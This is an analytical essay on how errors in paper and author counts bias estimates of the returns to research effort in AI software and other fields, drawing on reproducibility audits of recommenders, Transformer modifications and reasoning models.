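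If an estimate leaves out these costs while they grow, the time researchers waste on false results stays in I. The slower progress then raises the estimated β, which makes the subject look harder than it is. This matters for forecasts because a laboratory that tests its own results fairly could avoid much of the waste but would still face the subject's growing difficulty.

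## How large is the bias, and in which direction?

Papers that don't attempt to improve A distort the estimate of r only if their share of the count changes during the years studied. The estimate is too low if the share of real attempts falls and too high if it rises. The size of the error depends on how fast that share changes relative to growth in the count. Halving the share of real attempts would raise the growth-rate estimate by about an eighth for computer vision, but would nearly double it for linear programming.

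Call the measured count m and the real share s. The true research input is then:

I = s × m

In the earlier example, the later year has 200 papers, s is 0.8, and I is 160. If we count authors instead of papers, s is the fraction of their work that aims to improve A.

### When the share stays the same

Suppose that s never changes. Putting s × m into the Jones law gives:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × (s × m)^λ = (θ × s^λ) × A^(−β) × m^λ

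The share is now part of the constant, along with θ. Fitting the law to the raw count therefore gives the correct λ and β, and so the correct r, but an estimate of θ that is too small by the factor s^λ.

If the share of papers that represent effort stays constant, its size does not affect r. If a field publishes 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 papers in successive years and only a tenth of them represent effort, the true input is 100, 200 and 400. Both series double every year, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of either one gives the same r. A finding that most papers in a field are worthless is therefore a reason to change r only if that proportion has changed.

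The bias does change the measured level of research productivity. Suppose that efficiency grows by 40 per cent in a year with 2,000 papers, or 20 percentage points per thousand papers. If s is 0.25, only 500 papers represent the effort behind that growth, and the true figure is 80 points per thousand. The raw count understates the productivity of a real paper by a factor of 1/s, here 4. This matters when estimating what a hundred competent researchers could achieve, or when comparing two fields with different values of s. It does not affect the estimate of how quickly a subject becomes harder.

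### When the share changes

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. If g_m is the growth rate of the count and g_s that of the share, the true input grows at g_m + g_s, where g_s is negative if the share is falling. So:

estimated r = g_A / g_m

true r = g_A / (g_m + g_s)

true r = estimated r × 1 / (1 + g_s/g_m)

The correction depends only on the ratio g_s/g_m. The table gives it for several values.

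| Change in the real share, relative to growth in the count | Multiply the estimated r by |
|---|---|
| Falls three-quarters as fast as the count grows | 4 |
| Falls half as fast | 2 |
| Falls a quarter as fast | 1.33 |
| Falls a tenth as fast | 1.11 |
| Constant | 1 |
| Rises a quarter as fast | 0.8 |
| Rises half as fast | 0.67 |

A falling share has a larger effect than one that rises at the same rate. If the share falls as fast as the count grows, real effort has not grown, and the formula gives no finite value for r.

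The calculations below show how much a change in the share s could matter for software. Erdil and colleagues did not estimate s, so the calculations assume a change in it and apply that change to their published results. Counting doublings is easiest, because halving the share removes exactly one doubling from the input, however long the halving takes.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled 13.3 times in ten years, and the number of authors doubled 9.2 times. If the real share halved over the decade, real effort doubled only 8.2 times, and r is 13.3/8.2, or about 1.6.

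In linear programming, efficiency doubled 3.2 times in 20 years, while the number of authors doubled 2.1 times. If the real share halved, real effort doubled only 1.1 times, so r is about 2.9.

The table repeats the calculation for all four fields and adds the opposite case, in which the real share doubled. The share can double only if it began at half or less.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency | Doublings of authors | Growth-rate estimate of r | r if the share halved | r if the share doubled |
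|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 10 years | 13.3 | 9.2 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4 years | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.66 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| SAT solvers, 21 years | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Linear programming, 20 years | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.51 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The same change in the share matters more in slowly growing fields because it is larger relative to the growth of the count. In computer vision, halving the share over ten years lowers the input's annual growth rate by about 7 percentage points, from about 64 per cent (both as continuous rates). In linear programming, halving it over 20 years lowers the rate by only 3.5 points, but from 7.3 per cent.

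Reinforcement learning grew quickly, but its estimate is also fragile because Erdil and colleagues had only four years of data. A halving of the share stops mattering only after a field's paper count has doubled many times, through either fast growth or a long record.

The method can fail badly in a slow field if the real share falls by a larger amount. If the share dropped from 80 to 20 per cent, r would be about 1.9 for computer vision and about 32 for linear programming, where real effort would have risen by only 7 per cent in 20 years. An r of 32 is hard to believe, but a large fall in the share is not absurd. The OpenAlex label for linear programming probably also covers people who use existing software to plan deliveries or crops, and their numbers may not have grown at the same rate as those of the people who improve that software.

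A falling share also makes the subject look harder than it is. With λ = 1, β for linear programming is about 0.66 using the raw count and about 0.35 using the halved share. In computer vision, β falls only from 0.69 to 0.61.

For computer vision, the bias is small compared with the uncertainty that Erdil and colleagues already reported. Raising both ends of their 90 per cent interval by an eighth gives roughly 0.9 to 2.7, which still includes 1. Applying the correction to their median of 1.08 for linear programming would require redoing the analysis, because their prior for the starting speed of progress depends on the growth in the number of authors and so changes with the input.

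### When would the correction move r across 1?

The true r is above 1 if efficiency grows faster than real effort, which means that g_A is larger than g_m + g_s. Since g_A equals the estimated r times g_m, this condition becomes:

g_s/g_m < estimated r − 1

For computer vision the right-hand side is 0.45, so the true r was above 1 unless the real share grew more than 45 per cent as fast as the number of authors. The number of authors doubled 9.2 times in ten years, so the share would have had to rise about 18-fold, which is possible only if it began below 6 per cent. A change of that size seems very unlikely. In linear programming, a rise from 40 to 84 per cent would have been enough to bring r down to 1, so the finding that r is above 1 is much less secure there.

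Some estimates are even closer to 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an estimate for language models with a 90 per cent interval wholly above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that interval as 1.07 to 3.21. The lower end would fall to 1 if the real share grew at just 7 per cent of the growth rate of papers, which is a 1.6-fold rise in the share over ten doublings of the paper count.

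If an estimate is below 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the true value could be above 1 only if the share is falling. For an estimate of 0.8, the share would have to fall at more than a fifth of the rate at which the count grows, which means halving in less than ten years if the count doubles every two.

People who distrust paper counts usually suspect that worthless papers have become more common. If they are right, and the measured progress in A is sound, the returns to research effort are higher than the published estimates. That would strengthen the case for r above 1, though some people raise the suspicion as a reason to doubt it.

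### Effort that the count leaves out

The count can also miss work that contributed to A's improvement. Chan and colleagues point out that an author count drawn too narrowly leaves out neighbouring fields, which gives the wrong r unless the number of researchers in those fields grows at the same rate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It commonly uses residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the effort behind it.

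If x is the relevant effort outside the count, the true input is s × m + x. Suppose all the published papers represent effort and their number rises from 900 to 3,600, while unpublished work inside companies rises from the equivalent of 100 papers to 4,400. The paper count doubles twice, but total effort doubles three times, from 1,000 to 8,000. If efficiency doubles four times, the paper count gives r = 2, but the true value is 1.33.

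A falling real share would offset part of this error. If only half of the 3,600 later papers represented effort, total effort would have risen from 1,000 to 6,200 and r would be about 1.5, so the estimate of 2 would still be too high.

According to the article on language models, staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. An estimate based only on companies' inputs therefore gives an r that is too low, because adding universities would slow the measured growth of inputs. This difference biases a paper count in the opposite direction, because papers cover university research better than company research, some of which is unpublished. The overall bias in a paper count therefore depends on whether the share of published gains that are real has fallen fast enough to outweigh the growth of unpublished work.

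### Random errors and regressions

When researchers have a figure for every year, they can estimate λ and β separately instead of dividing one growth rate by another. The usual tool is regression, which finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data. The Jones law becomes a straight line after taking logarithms:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I

Erdil and colleagues derive a version of this equation for data measured at intervals. If the regression uses the count m in place of I, the logged input is off by −log s. If the share s is constant, this error is the same every year, so it is absorbed into log θ and causes no bias. *Measurement Error*, a set of teaching notes, states the general rule that only variation in the error causes bias.

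Suppose instead that the share wobbles from year to year with no trend. Papers may pile up in one year because a conference moved its deadline, or a catalogue may change how it labels them. The count then jumps without any matching change in progress, and the regression concludes from these jumps that extra effort achieves little. The fitted λ is too small. Statisticians call this attenuation. With log I as the only explanatory variable, the fitted coefficient is the true one multiplied by:

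var(log I) / (var(log I) + var(error))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely a series is spread around its average. An error with a variance of 5 per cent of that of log I would lower the coefficient by about 5 per cent.

The Jones regression also includes log A, which makes the problem much worse. Effort and efficiency usually rise together, so most of the movement in log I is also movement in log A. The regression can estimate λ only from the small part of log I that log A does not explain, while the measurement error stays as large as before. *Classical Measurement Error* (2019), an econometrics blog post, says that even small errors can have enormous consequences in a regression with several variables, and that an error in one variable usually distorts the coefficients of others correlated with it. An error in the input therefore affects β as well.

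In a constructed example that shows both effects, effort grows by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 30 per cent, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r = 1.5. Five per cent of the variance of log I is unrelated to log A. The table shows the average result that a regression with very many years of data would give as the random error grows. The last two columns repeat the exercise for a field where progress is slowing because β is 0.5, so the true r is 1.2.

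| Variance of the error, relative to log I | Fitted λ | Steady progress: fitted β | Steady progress: fitted r | Slowing progress: fitted β | Slowing progress: fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

An error of only 5 per cent halves the estimate of λ, and under steady progress the estimate of β falls by the same proportion. Each unit of log A comes with two-thirds of a unit of log I, so if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, rising effort raises the growth rate by 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and rising difficulty lowers it by 0.4. If the regression underestimates λ at 0.3, rising effort appears to raise the growth rate by only 0.2. A fitted β of 0.4 would then predict a slowdown that did not happen, so the best fit has β = 0.2. The ratio λ/β stays at 1.5,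 which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort.

This protection fails when progress slows. Part of β then reflects an actual slowdown, and that part does not shrink when λ does. In the last column, random error alone lowers r from 1.2 to 0.67. If progress had sped up instead, r would have been too high.

A steady trend in the real share affects the exponents differently. If the share falls smoothly as A rises, the regression cannot distinguish the extra worthless papers from growing difficulty, so it estimates λ correctly but overestimates β. This gives the same error in r as the formula based on growth rates. A field's real share may well both decline and fluctuate.

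### The United States economy

The best test of these ideas on long yearly series is Erdil and colleagues' reanalysis of the data Bloom and colleagues had assembled for the United States economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so the growth-rate estimate of r is 0.27. Erdil and colleagues could not use the plain regression, because productivity fell in some years and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. They instead fitted a version of the Jones law that allows for random fluctuations.

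| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| r | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, leaving out fits with negative λ | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard errors come from refitting the model 100 times (bootstrapping). In six runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Those runs produce wild values of r, and because λ and β both vary so widely, Erdil and colleagues consider the true standard error of r to be infinite. Without those six runs, r stays close to the ratio of the growth rates.

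The correlation of 0.974 between the two series explains this pattern. The square of 0.974 is about 0.95, so only about 5 per cent of the variance in the logged input is independent of productivity. If random error made up half of that 5 per cent, the fitted λ would be half its true value. An error of about 15 per cent in a typical year would be enough to do this in a series that rises smoothly at 5.15 per cent a year for 66 years. An error of that size seems quite possible, since Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of researchers from investment in intellectual property and the earnings of male graduates.

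The p-value for the hypothesis that the research input had no effect falls from 0.13 to about 0.06 when judged by the six negative runs, which is still inconclusive. Erdil and colleagues thought this weak result strengthened Guzey and colleagues' objections to the choice of input.

That goes further than the data allow. A noisy input would produce a weak result like this one, but so would a perfectly measured input that rose almost in step with productivity. The data amount to only about three independent years, so the test could hardly have given a clear answer either way.

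The small standard error of 0.056 doesn't show that the input is measured accurately, because it leaves out any trend in the share of this research that aimed at raising productivity. If that share halved over the 66 years, input growth was about 4.1 per cent a year instead of 5.15, and r was 0.34 instead of 0.27, a difference larger than the standard error. But the share would have had to fall about twelvefold to bring r up to 1, so the finding of low returns for the whole economy is fairly safe from this kind of error.

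The Stockfish chess program provides more informative data for a regression, because trials per day and efficiency did not rise in step. The standard error was 0.079 for λ and 0.066 for β, and the evidence against trials having no effect was much stronger (p = 0.004). Here r is not close to the ratio of the growth rates, so random error in the trial count would change its estimate. Counting trials treats a minor adjustment and an ambitious rewrite as equal effort, which could introduce such error. If this had made the estimate of λ a fifth lower than its true value, a rough version of the calculation used for slowing progress gives λ ≈ 0.49, β ≈ 0.52 and r ≈ 0.95, compared with the published r of 0.83.

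### Where the formula breaks down

The correction for a changing share assumes that the count, the share and efficiency all change at steady rates. A sudden change in the share takes time to affect A, because A reflects all the research done so far. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so r = 1, and the count doubles every year for ten years. The share halves once, at a time that differs from case to case.

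| When the share halves | Doublings of efficiency | r from the raw count | r after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the first year | 9.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gradually over the ten years | 9.2 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| At the start of the last year | 9.6 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

The correction works well when the fall is early or gradual, but it is too large when the fall is late. Setting λ and β to 0.4, close to the values for Stockfish, raises the overshoot after a late fall from 6 to 9 per cent. The correction should therefore be smaller than the formula gives for a field in which worthless papers multiplied only in the last year or two.

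Reverse causation is a separate source of bias, because fields that look promising attract more researchers. Suppose a breakthrough makes improvements easier to find for three years. If new authors arrive during those years, a regression attributes to them gains that would have come without them, and the estimate of λ is too high. If they arrive only after the easy gains have gone, the number of authors rises as progress slows, and the estimate is too low. Erdil and colleagues accept that this could change their result for Stockfish in either direction.

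Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. A grant budget cut made for reasons unrelated to the science might work. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data but did not find one.

Estimating r by dividing growth rates is less exposed to reverse causation. Under the Jones law, if θ is constant and growth is steady, the ratio of the growth rates equals r, whatever drew the researchers in. But if they came because θ itself was rising, for instance because faster computers made every idea easier to test, the estimate exceeds the true r by g_θ/(β × g_I). With β = 1, θ growing at 10 per cent a year and effort at 50 per cent, the estimate is too high by 0.2.

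A boom can also lower the real share, because some of the people it attracts want a publication more than a better method. The error in the count is then largest when the count grows fastest, so it is not random, and the rule that errors pull λ towards zero no longer holds in general. *Measurement Error* warns that such errors can bias a coefficient in either direction by an unknown amount. The result is still clear in one simple case, where the count quadruples every time real effort doubles. The fitted λ is then half the true one, β is correct, and r is half of what it should be. Reverse causation during the same boom could raise the fitted λ again, so a reasonable-looking value does not show that the count is accurate.

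## How many published gains have failed to hold up, and has the share changed?

When researchers rerun published comparisons on fair terms, they usually find that many of the gains disappear, and in some fields nearly all of them. The bias in r depends on how the share of published gains that are real changes over time, but most of these audits cover one field over one period. The few that allow a comparison between periods are consistent with anything from a fall in that share of about 4 per cent a year to a rise of about 3 per cent a year.

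### Search engines

The audit with the longest record concerns search engines. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues examined the papers at two conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. They found 108 that reported scores on the standard test collections of TREC, a public competition for search systems. Of these, 90 aimed to improve search results, and most of the others concerned speed or searching across several machines.

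Scores on the main task, ordinary searches of a fixed set of documents, showed no upward trend in eleven years. Hardly any paper beat the best system from the original competition, although later teams had the benefit of hindsight. On one collection, a free search program called Terrier beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

A typical team improved on a weak baseline and finished roughly where others had been years before. If each of 90 papers had instead improved the best earlier score by 1 per cent, scores would have risen about 2.4-fold. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, partly blame teams' habit of reporting only their own experiments, which hides the lack of overall progress.

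This audit gives no failure rate because the team compared published scores and did not rerun the methods. Some of the gains may have been real for anyone using the weak baseline. Scores improved on one web search task, so the stagnation was not universal. Nearly a decade later, Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still compared their results against cherry-picked baselines.

Scores on the main task were flat from the first year to the last, so there is no sign that lasting gains became more or less common.

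### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest products, songs or films to users. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked at 18 new recommendation methods from leading conferences and could get only 7 of them to run. Simple older methods often beat 6 of those 7.

A longer version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covers 26 papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommendation. When code was missing or broken, the team wrote to all of a paper's authors and waited 30 days for a reply. They could test 12 of the papers. For each, they kept the original data and scoring rules but also tuned a set of older methods, trying 50 settings per method.

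In 8 of the 12 cases, simple methods such as nearest neighbours (recommending what similar users liked) beat the neural network. Adding older machine-learning methods to the comparison raised the count to 11. The one remaining neural network was clearly better on only one data set.

The failure rate is therefore 92 per cent among the papers that could be tested. For the whole group, it would be between 42 per cent, if the gains in the other 14 papers were all real, and 96 per cent, if none were.

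Two members of this team later repeated the exercise on newer work. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, studied systems that try to infer why someone is browsing, for example to buy a present for a friend. They found 13 papers from the previous four years in highly ranked outlets and could run the systems from 5 of them. Each of the five lost to at least one traditional method.

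One of the five papers reported that its method's top 20 recommendations contained 17.9 per cent of the items a user had chosen in the Gowalla data set. When Shehzad and colleagues ran the code that came with the paper, they got 13.3 per cent. Better settings from another team raised this to 17.3 per cent, so the original claim was nearly right. But a simple method that the paper had left out of its comparison, based on random walks between users and items, reached 18.3 per cent once tuned.

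Shehzad and colleagues found that, in another paper, training data had leaked into the test data for 17,290 of the 23,566 users in a music data set. After they rebuilt the split between training and test data, simple methods beat the paper's new system on that data set too.

This is a rare before-and-after comparison by overlapping teams using similar rules. The share of papers that could be run hardly changed, from 7 of 18 in the first 2019 study to 5 of 13. The share of gains that held up went from 1 of 12 to 0 of 5, but these samples are tiny. The exact 95 per cent intervals are 0.2 to 38 per cent for the earlier papers and 0 to 52 per cent for the later ones, so the true share could have risen or fallen a great deal without the change showing up in these studies. The later study also covers a narrower type of system.

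### Changes to the Transformer

Audits of the Transformer matter more for AI software, since a better Transformer directly reduces the computing power needed to reach a given performance. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. They trained each version with the same settings and with about the same computation or size as an unmodified baseline of 223 million parameters. To check their work, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new implementation was correct.

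Narang and colleagues concluded that most of the changes they tested did not meaningfully improve performance, but gave no exact fraction. Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 finished training with a lower prediction error on new text than the baseline. Several of the 15 had more parameters or ran more slowly than the baseline, and some beat it by only a tiny margin.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 changes proposed between 2020 and 2026. They used larger models, with 1.2 billion parameters, and judged them by average accuracy on 12 standard tests of language and reasoning. They also trained the baseline three times to measure how much its score varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

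Twelve of the 19 changes scored above the baseline average, but only six did so by more than two standard deviations. With 19 comparisons, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one useless change will pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a stricter threshold, which only two changes passed. One of the two failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

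| Standard for a gain that holds up | Changes up to 2021 | Changes from 2020–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement over the baseline | 15 of 51 (29%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| A meaningful improvement | about 5 of 40 (12%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Also passes the stricter threshold | not tested | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Also trains at 3 billion parameters | not tested | 1 of 19 (5%) |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the earlier study with the figure of about 5 in the second row. Whether the share of lasting gains rose or fell depends on which row of the later study is compared with that figure. They consider their result consistent with the earlier one in order of magnitude, and the numbers can't support a much stronger claim.

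The strictest count of gains that held up is probably too low. All seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues trained that larger baseline only once, so an unusually low score could have made all seven changes look better than they are. Still, the gaps are 4 to 8 times the standard deviation at the smaller size.

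The two sets of changes also differ in ways that could hide a trend. Zhao and colleagues only included methods with at least one published test at 500 million parameters or more, which favours methods that had already worked on fairly large models. But their baseline was harder to beat because it already contained earlier improvements, including SwiGLU, a change to part of the network that was among the best performers in 2021. A close relative, GeGLU, appears in both studies. It clearly beat the plain 2021 baseline but made no detectable difference when it replaced SwiGLU, so its gain was real, but the newer baseline already included an equivalent one.

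A method could fail in these studies even if its published gain was real, because both teams kept the training settings fixed and some methods may need different ones. Narang and colleagues tested this on one variant, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. Only two improved on the first result, and neither matched the baseline. Zhao and colleagues did no tuning for individual methods, and they acknowledge that a method that failed at 3 billion parameters might work with adjusted settings.

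### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Since late 2024, many researchers have tried to improve how language models solve mathematical problems, often through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested a large group of these models on the same software, using the best settings for each.

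One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small tests could differ by up to 15 points between runs of the same model, so they averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones.

The results depended on the starting model. Ten of the models were made by applying reinforcement learning to small versions of DeepSeek-R1 that had been trained to imitate the full model. Two were meant to give shorter answers, so an accuracy test is the wrong way to judge them. Of the other eight, five showed no significant gain, including three from a project that had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent. Two improved modestly on the 2024 questions but much less on the 2025 ones, which suggests overfitting to the older test. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved clearly across the tests.

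Reinforcement learning did improve all seven models that started without such training, but only one of them consistently beat a model that had received ordinary instruction tuning (training on examples of questions with good answers). The six models that learned from worked solutions by stronger models also improved.

Of the 21 models that remain after excluding the two built for shorter answers, 5 (24 per cent) showed no gain over their starting point. If a model must also generalise and beat the ordinary alternative to count as a success, 13 (62 per cent) failed. There are no earlier figures to compare these with, so this audit cannot show whether the share has changed.

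The two excluded models also show how auditors can misjudge effort. Shorter answers take less computing power, so work on them is an attempt to raise A if A accounts for the computing power needed to run a system. Auditors who scored every paper on accuracy would record that work as a failure.

### What the audits cover

Two other audits do not give the kind of failure rate needed here. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations for fluid flow. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak one for the comparison. Some of those 60 gains might survive a fair comparison. The reviewed papers also do not aim at A, so they fall outside the real share for AI.

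*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 papers on pruning, which removes parameters from a network to make it more efficient to run. It found that the papers shared so few benchmarks that it was hard to tell how much progress the field had made in three decades.

| Field | Papers or methods from | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
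| Search engines (Armstrong and colleagues) | 1998–2008 | 90 papers, by published scores | no rate, scores flat on the main task |
| Neural recommenders (Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues) | 2015–2018 | 12 of 26 papers | 92% |
| Intent-aware recommenders (Shehzad and colleagues) | about 2020–2024 | 5 of 13 papers | 100% |
| Transformer changes (Narang and colleagues) | up to 2021 | 51 variants | 71–88% |
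| Transformer changes (Zhao and colleagues) | 2020–2026 | 19 changes | 37–95% |
| Fluid equations (McGreivy and Hakim) | up to 2024 | 76 papers, by reading | 79% used a weak baseline |
| Reasoning models (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 21 models | 24–62% |

These rates should not be applied to machine learning as a whole, because researchers tend to audit a field when they already suspect a problem. They have little reason to check one where gains hold up. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, began their audit because they had noticed inconsistent claims about reasoning, and the recommender studies followed earlier warnings about weak baselines.

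### Broader attempts to reproduce papers

Some recent projects avoid this selection problem by drawing papers from a whole conference. However, most of them test whether someone else can reproduce a paper's reported number, not whether its gain over the baseline is real.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 73 of the 400 attempts (18%) succeeded, but a failed attempt does not necessarily mean that the published gain was illusory.

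The details point to a different cause, the agents themselves. On average, failed attempts used only 29 per cent of the computing power available to them. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Even when the original team had released its code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced only 41 per cent of the papers. When the agents had to train the model themselves, the share ranged from 15 to 27 per cent across the four agents. All four attempted the same papers, so the difference came from the agents.

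People are better at reproducing papers, at least when they persist. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their code and succeeded with 162 (64 per cent).

The largest project took place in summer 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked volunteers with coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid's summary of the results, reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers, and 266 papers reproduced fully. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

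That last figure could come from a small minority of claims, because the project extracted about 16 claims per paper. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, which was enough only for small experiments.

*ReproBridge* (2026), a smaller study, had more success with a favourable sample of 36 prominent ICML papers with working code. Of 1,463 measurements, 70 per cent had numerically compatible reference results. The measurements cover only each paper's own method, not the baselines, so a recommender paper with a badly tuned baseline could still score perfectly.

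In chronological order, these projects had success rates of 64, 18, 51 and 70 per cent. The rates cannot show whether papers have become more reliable, because each project used different people or agents, a different budget and a different definition of success.

### From failed gains to the real share

Even a perfect failure rate would not give the real share, because honest attempts that fail still count as effort. Let f be the fraction of papers whose gains are illusory, and let h be the fraction of those papers that were honest attempts with a reasonable amount of work behind them. If all the papers aim at A, the real share is:

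s = 1 − (1 − h) × f

Suppose f is 80 per cent. If half of the failed papers were honest attempts, s is 60 per cent. If four-fifths were, s is 84 per cent. If all of them were, s is 100 per cent, whatever the value of f.

By the same formula, if f rises from 60 to 80 per cent, s falls only from 88 to 84 per cent when h is four-fifths, but from 52 to 36 per cent when h is one-fifth. The audits estimate f but not h.

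A shift in h could also change s while f stays the same. In a field where 80 per cent of gains fail every year, nearly all the failures might at first come from people testing serious ideas. Ten years later, half might come from students who need a publication. Audits in both years would find the same failure rate, even though the real share had fallen sharply. The flat scores in search research therefore do not rule out a change in s.

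Audits also cover different papers from the counts. They usually sample papers from prestigious conferences, while a catalogue such as OpenAlex also includes minor journals and papers that never passed review. If the number of papers from outside the prestigious conferences grew faster, and those papers contained less effort, s could fall among the counted papers while staying steady among the audited ones.

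### More submissions, more mistakes

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. They doubled about every 22 months, a continuous growth rate of 37 per cent a year. This is almost the same pace as the 23-month doubling in machine-learning papers per month up to 2023. The eight-year average therefore shows no obvious break from the earlier trend, although it uses only the first and last years and could hide a jump in the last year or two.

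Submissions are also a poor measure of effort because teams can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Adding up submissions across conferences therefore counts some work several times. If conferences became more selective, the total would grow without any new research.

Bianchi and colleagues also provide the only yearly data on quality among these studies. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. For ICLR, it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025.

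Human reviewers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83 per cent. In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, the system found 60 per cent. Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and NeurIPS changed its rules on appendices during the period. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis using only the first ten pages of each paper, and mistakes still increased.

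These mistakes are mostly slips, and a paper with a wrong formula may still report a real gain. A rise in slips could mean that researchers put less effort into each paper, since people in a hurry make more of them. It could also mean that papers contain more mathematics, since more than half of the mistakes were mathematical.

### Machine-written papers

Language models can now draft whole papers, which could make paper counts stop reflecting research effort much faster than a gradual decline in care would. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a benchmark that graded 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted 10 of them. Human reviewers then reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their reviews of those 10.

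Automated reviewing is therefore an unreliable way to remove such papers from a count. In another study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, language models gave machine-written papers an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

Using a language model to help write papers can raise the number published without raising research effort. Suppose a researcher runs all her own experiments and normally spends a fifth of her time writing. If a language model halves the writing time, each paper takes 10 per cent less work. If she spends the saved time on further projects, she will publish about 11 per cent more papers a year with the same effort, and a paper count would overstate the growth in effort by that amount.

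If machine-written papers that took almost no human work rise from nothing to 10 per cent of the count in two years, the real share falls by about 5 per cent a year. If they reach 30 per cent, it falls by about 18 per cent a year, or 4.5 per cent a year when averaged over the eight years of the ICLR figures.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four fields using author counts that end in 2022 or earlier, when machine-written papers can hardly have affected the counts. Such papers will be a problem for anyone who extends those series to 2026.

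### A range for the change in the real share

Three sets of evidence can give a rough yearly change in s. Two are the before-and-after comparisons for recommenders and Transformers, each spanning about five years. Converting these into changes in s requires a value for h, so the table assumes that half of the failed papers were honest attempts.

The third is the count of mistakes. For this, the table assumes that a fifth of papers contained no real effort at the start, and that this fraction grew as fast as the number of mistakes per paper. This is a guess, but it gives an idea of scale.

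| Evidence | Real share at start | Real share at end | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, 11 of 12 failures to 5 of 5 | 54% | 50% | −1.6% |
| Transformer changes, strictest standard | 56% | 53% | −1.3% |
| Transformer changes, two standard deviations | 56% | 66% | +3.1% |
| Mistakes at NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 80% | 69% | −3.7% |
| Mistakes at ICLR, 2018–2025 | 80% | 75% | −1.0% |

The results range from a fall of about 4 per cent a year to a rise of about 3 per cent, with a middle value of a 1.3 per cent fall. The rise is the least convincing result because Zhao and colleagues chose changes that had already worked on fairly large models.

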